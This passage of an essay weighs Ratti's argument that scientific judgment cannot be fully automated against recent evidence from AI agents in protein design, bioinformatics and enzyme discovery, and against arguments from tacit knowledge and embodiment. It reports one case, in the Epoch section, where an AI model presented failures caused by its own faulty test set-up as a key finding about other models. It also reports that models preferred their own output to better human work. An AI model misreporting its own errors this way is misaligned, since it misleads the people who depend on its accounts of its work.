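Somebody has to choose *b*, which sets how much sensitivity counts relative to precision. In the enhancer example, model A scores higher than model B when *b* is 2 (0.77 to 0.50), but lower when *b* is 0.5 (0.69 to 0.75). People also have to choose between conflicting aims. For instance, medical records from a poorly served area may make a dataset more representative, but they may be full of gaps. Ratti concludes that such choices give scientists at least partial control, however opaque the network is. In 2020 he had used similar choices as evidence for phronesis, but here he makes the point without appealing to phronesis or human biology.

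He then concedes, as he had not in 2020, that people have to work in ways that suit a tool to get good results from it, and that this can change what they aim for. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms. ML is better at prediction and classification, so biologists who rely on it tend to prioritize those aims. Ratti writes that human control can therefore be "in principle only partial". He suspects that all scientific methods have some influence of this kind.

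This concession weakens his first answer to Humphreys. Classifying tumours leaves scientists in control if classification is what they wanted, but on Ratti's own account, they now pursue classification partly because of the limits of ML.

In 2020 Ratti argued that nobody could fully automate science. He now asks how much control scientists keep, which can vary with the tool or aim. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument, but it fits awkwardly with the new one. He notes that scientists have historically sought epistemic control partly by replacing personal judgments with impersonal standards, because nobody can track or trace a tacit judgment. The trained intuition he defended in 2020 is tacit, so it would be as hard to trace as a neural network.

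## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

### Do the six decisions still need people?

When Ratti wrote his chapter, somebody had to choose, set up and run every algorithm he discussed. AI companies now offer *agents*, language models that plan a task, write and run code, and work for hours with little supervision. Agents can make some of the choices that Ratti reserved for people, so researchers can test how good those choices are.

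Protein design provides evidence about choosing methods. Experts usually spend days or weeks steering specialised software to design a protein that binds to a given target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a trial in which two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and found working binders for 14 of the targets. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic also found that its Mythos 5 model, working alone, matched or beat skilled operators at choosing binding sites, selecting and running design tools, and recovering from failures. These choices depend on the particular protein, much as Ratti's six decisions depend on the particular dataset. But people chose the targets, and a laboratory could measure whether each design worked, so the models did not have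 to decide what would count as success.

Results in biology are often less clear. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted how patients would respond to the drug, and confirmed the effect in two groups. A year later, a study of people with pre-diabetes found no effect, and then an analysis of five pooled groups found it again. Small differences in study design had changed the result. Mythos solved about 30 per cent of 23 questions that had stumped human experts on Anthropic's own test of such work, according to Techmeme's *Anthropic unveils BioMysteryBench to test Claude's bioinformatics skills against human experts*.

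Selecting features needs less human help than it used to. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model, Evo 2, to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, using about nine trillion letters of DNA. Nobody specified which measurements mattered. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found patterns that match known features of genomes, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. People still chose which genomes to include and, as a safety precaution, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. Van Stan, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Is Biology Necessary to Advance Biology?*, add that such a pattern is only a candidate for a new biological concept until somebody names it, finds a way to measure it and checks that it holds elsewhere.

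Language models can also interpret the groups that unsupervised learning produces. In 2024 Wenpin Hou and Zhicheng Ji tested GPT-4 on groups of cells that an algorithm had formed from gene activity. Given the most distinctive genes of each group, the model named cell types that mostly matched those experts had chosen. Hou and Ji still advised researchers to have an expert check the names before relying on them. Agreement with experts also does not show how the model would handle a cell type that no expert has named.

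Labelling data is one part of curation, and people have measurably improved it. Snapshot Safari uses automatic cameras to photograph African wildlife and software to sort the images by species. The software sometimes mistakes a rare animal for a common one, such as a caracal for a lion. Van Stan and colleagues report that adding human volunteers cut the error rate for rare species from about 35 per cent to about 9 per cent. This supports Ratti only modestly, because volunteers' success probably didn't depend much on the long professional experience he has in mind, and somebody had already decided what the labels should be.

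### The CRISPR-like enzyme

The best test of whether AI can notice something unexpected comes from an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biologists have turned some into laboratory tools. Software that searches for new ones sorts sequences by features people choose in advance, so it misses any oddity those features don't cover. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic explain that this is why such surveys end with an expert reading the sequences. They wanted to know whether agents could do some of that reading.

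*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For 21.5 hours, without human input, the agents planned tasks, carried them out and reviewed one another's work. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but lacks the genes that normally accompany it.

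This looks much like what Vallor calls perceptual responsiveness, since the agent noticed an oddity and chose to pursue it. People still picked the enzyme family, reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory tests. Those tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active.

Accounts differ on how much people guided the agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not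 accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Who found the system first matters for credit but not for Ratti's argument, because an agent that independently rediscovered it would have shown the same ability. How much scientists steered the agents does matter to the argument, because if a scientist who already suspected something had pointed them towards the right stretch of DNA, the most important judgment would have been human.

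### Where agents still show poor judgment

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI rather than biology, has tested models on its own work. In November 2026 it graded six models by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

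*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This error fits Ratti's argument closely, because Ratti's example of missing data depends on the same distinction between gaps caused by a faulty set-up and gaps that are informative.

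Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a chemistry test in which Claude Opus 5, given a two-sentence prompt, analysed raw instrument files and corrected an error in its first pass. It put the compound's purity at 96.4 per cent, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33.

The Epoch results are evidence that current models' judgment is unreliable, but Ratti makes the stronger claim that machines cannot have judgment at all. The unreliability may also be temporary. Anthropic's best model scored 65 per cent in the October round, and its successor scored about 17 points higher in November. Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because a model now usually does it acceptably. But Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the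 work, since the remaining items may be the hardest.

### Can a machine learn a skill that nobody can state as rules?

Ratti's argument from opacity resembles a well-known point by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but cannot explain how. This seems to set a limit on computers:

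1. Experts cannot state the rules behind their judgments.
2. To automate a skill, a programmer has to state its rules.

Conclusion: nobody can automate expert judgment.

ML makes the second premise false, though it was plausible when programmers had to write out every step. Programs now recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, after training on many labelled photographs. The programmer writes the training procedure but not the rules for telling faces apart. Similarly, as Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automating the practice of science*, language models write coherent text although nobody has a complete scientific account of how language is produced.

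Ratti comes close to this reply himself when he notes that deep learning is opaque too. If engineers can build a network without understanding how it reaches its results, the opacity of human intuition does not prove that they could not build a machine with good judgment. A computer has to follow rules in the sense of carrying out calculations, but no person needs to have stated those rules beforehand. Phronesis lacks only rules that someone has stated beforehand.

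A machine's tacit skill may even be easier to study than a biologist's. Yoon and colleagues linked the agent's recognition of the repeats to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This helps explain how the agent recognized the pattern, but not why it judged the pattern worth reporting.

Learning from examples requires suitable examples, and Robin Hogarth, the psychologist on whom Ratti relies for his account of intuition, went on to study this condition. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), which he wrote with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, separates the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it. An environment is *kind* if the two match closely and *wicked* if they do not. Experience produces accurate intuitions only in kind environments, and in wicked ones it can make people confident but wrong.

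Hogarth (2001) describes a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and went from bed to bed without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients, so every case strengthened his trust in his own judgment.

Scientists often learn in wicked conditions too. A biologist who rejects a line of research seldom finds out whether it would have worked, and the projects she does choose may take years to produce results. So experience alone does not show that a researcher's intuition amounts to practical wisdom. Ratti's chapter says little about how to tell good intuitions from bad ones.

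The same condition applies to ML. A gene finder trained on human DNA and used on a mouse is working in a different setting from the one it learned in, which is Hogarth's definition of a wicked environment. Machines should therefore acquire good judgment most easily where examples are plentiful and feedback is quick, as in protein binding. Learning which questions deserve ten years of work should be harder. In Epoch's results, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, which fits this pattern but may have other explanations.

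### Does human biology affect the result?

Ratti's reply from biology concerns whether a computer would have the *same* intuitions as a biologist, not whether it could make equally good decisions. In the enhancer example, anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm should choose model A, whatever kind of body they have. Musslick and colleagues make the general point with aeroplanes, which fly well without flapping their wings.

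Van Stan and colleagues, most of whom are biologists, offer a stronger argument from embodiment because it concerns what scientists can discover. They accept that AI is good at finding new links between known things and working out how known mechanisms behave in new conditions. But some discoveries require a new concept. Ecologists could describe wolves hunting elk and elk eating willows long before they had the concept of a *trophic cascade*, in which the loss of a top predator changes a whole landscape. To form such a concept, someone must first notice that the existing vocabulary leaves something out.

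They imagine a marine biologist who feels that the water on a familiar reef is oddly "tacky" a few hours before a plankton bloom. If two states of the reef differ only in tackiness, a monitoring system that records only acidity and temperature will produce identical records for both, and no amount of computing power can then distinguish them. A biologist might notice the difference because she can sense things her instruments don't measure.

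In one real case, researchers sitting around a campfire were inspecting the paw prints of fishers, North American relatives of the weasel, when they began to suspect that the fine ridges were unique to each animal. They developed this hunch into a method for identifying individual fishers, whereas earlier records could show only that a fisher had been there.

Van Stan and colleagues argue that a robot with more sensors would still lack a living body. Heat, humidity and daylight affect biologists as they affect the organisms under study, and this shared history makes some changes feel wrong before anyone can say why. The researchers add that caring about a place gives a scientist a reason to return to a puzzling observation season after season.

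But every observer has blind spots, and people cannot feel magnetic fields or see ultraviolet light. A biologist and a robot with different senses would each notice some anomalies that the other missed. The argument therefore supports using varied observers more than giving human ones a special role. Van Stan and colleagues concede that shared biology hides some things as well as revealing others, and that clinicians' hunches do worse than statistical models on well-defined predictions. Their main claim, which they present as a hypothesis to test, is that conceptual breakthroughs depend on how far researchers share the physical conditions of what they study.

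One of their own examples counts against a strict version of that hypothesis. In 1932 Max Kleiber found that a mammal's metabolic rate rises with its body mass according to a simple rule:

metabolic rate = constant × mass^(3/4)

An animal's energy use rises roughly as the 3/4 power of its body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about 8 times as much energy (16^(3/4) = 8). A person or a program could find this pattern in a table of measurements without having anything in common with the animals.

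The argument from embodiment is also weaker for genomics, where Ratti finds his six decisions, than for fieldwork. A biologist reading DNA letters on a screen has no more bodily contact with them than an agent does. Still, the CRISPR-like system does not refute Van Stan and colleagues, because the agent went beyond the features that a standard search would use but described what it found with familiar concepts, such as repeats and reverse transcriptases.

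### Is science human by definition?

Ratti's last line of defence is that science, as we know it, is a human activity. If this is part of what "science" means, his conclusion follows in two steps:

1. Science is an activity that humans carry out.
2. In the automated scenario, humans carry out none of the activity.

Conclusion: whatever happens in the automated scenario is not science.

The argument is valid, but it makes the rest of his case unnecessary because it doesn't rely on any premise about phronesis, opacity or the human body. It would hold even if machines had better judgment than any biologist. It also leaves open whether machines could produce the same findings alone. Similarly, the world chess championship is restricted to human players, but that doesn't show that a computer cannot find the best move.

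Some machines already produce findings with little help. Musslick and colleagues describe Adam, a robot that investigated yeast and identified genes for enzymes that biologists knew the yeast had but could not trace to a gene. People had set the range of hypotheses and experiments open to it, so this was still hybrid science. If a later machine set that range itself and found the same genes, its findings would be just as true and useful even if people refused to call its work science.

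Ratti's definition is more defensible as a claim about what science is for. Musslick and colleagues distinguish between limits set by the goals of science and limits set by technology. Society's changing needs help determine which questions are worth asking, so people arguably ought to stay involved. Science also has its own aims, including prediction, control and explanation, which can conflict. In applied work, such as finding a drug, accurate prediction may be enough, so the case for automation is stronger. In basic science, people may value their own understanding more than extra accuracy.

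On the technological side, they name four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scarce data, calculations too large to complete, laboratory equipment that is difficult to build, and goals too subjective to specify for a machine. Ratti's argument mostly concerns the last. He says little about equipment, which may hold back automation in biology for longer, because a robot that can carry out delicate brain recordings may be harder to build than a program that can plan them.

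Musslick and colleagues treat how far automation will go as an open empirical question, whereas Ratti calls the question of whether computers can fully perform science ill-posed. Musslick and colleagues also describe a *paradox of automation*, in which people intervene less often as an imperfect system becomes more efficient, but each intervention matters more because an uncorrected error can spread through everything that follows. An error-free system would remove the paradox but not the aim of human understanding. Such a system could find a drug that nobody understands, and people would still have to study its results to understand them.
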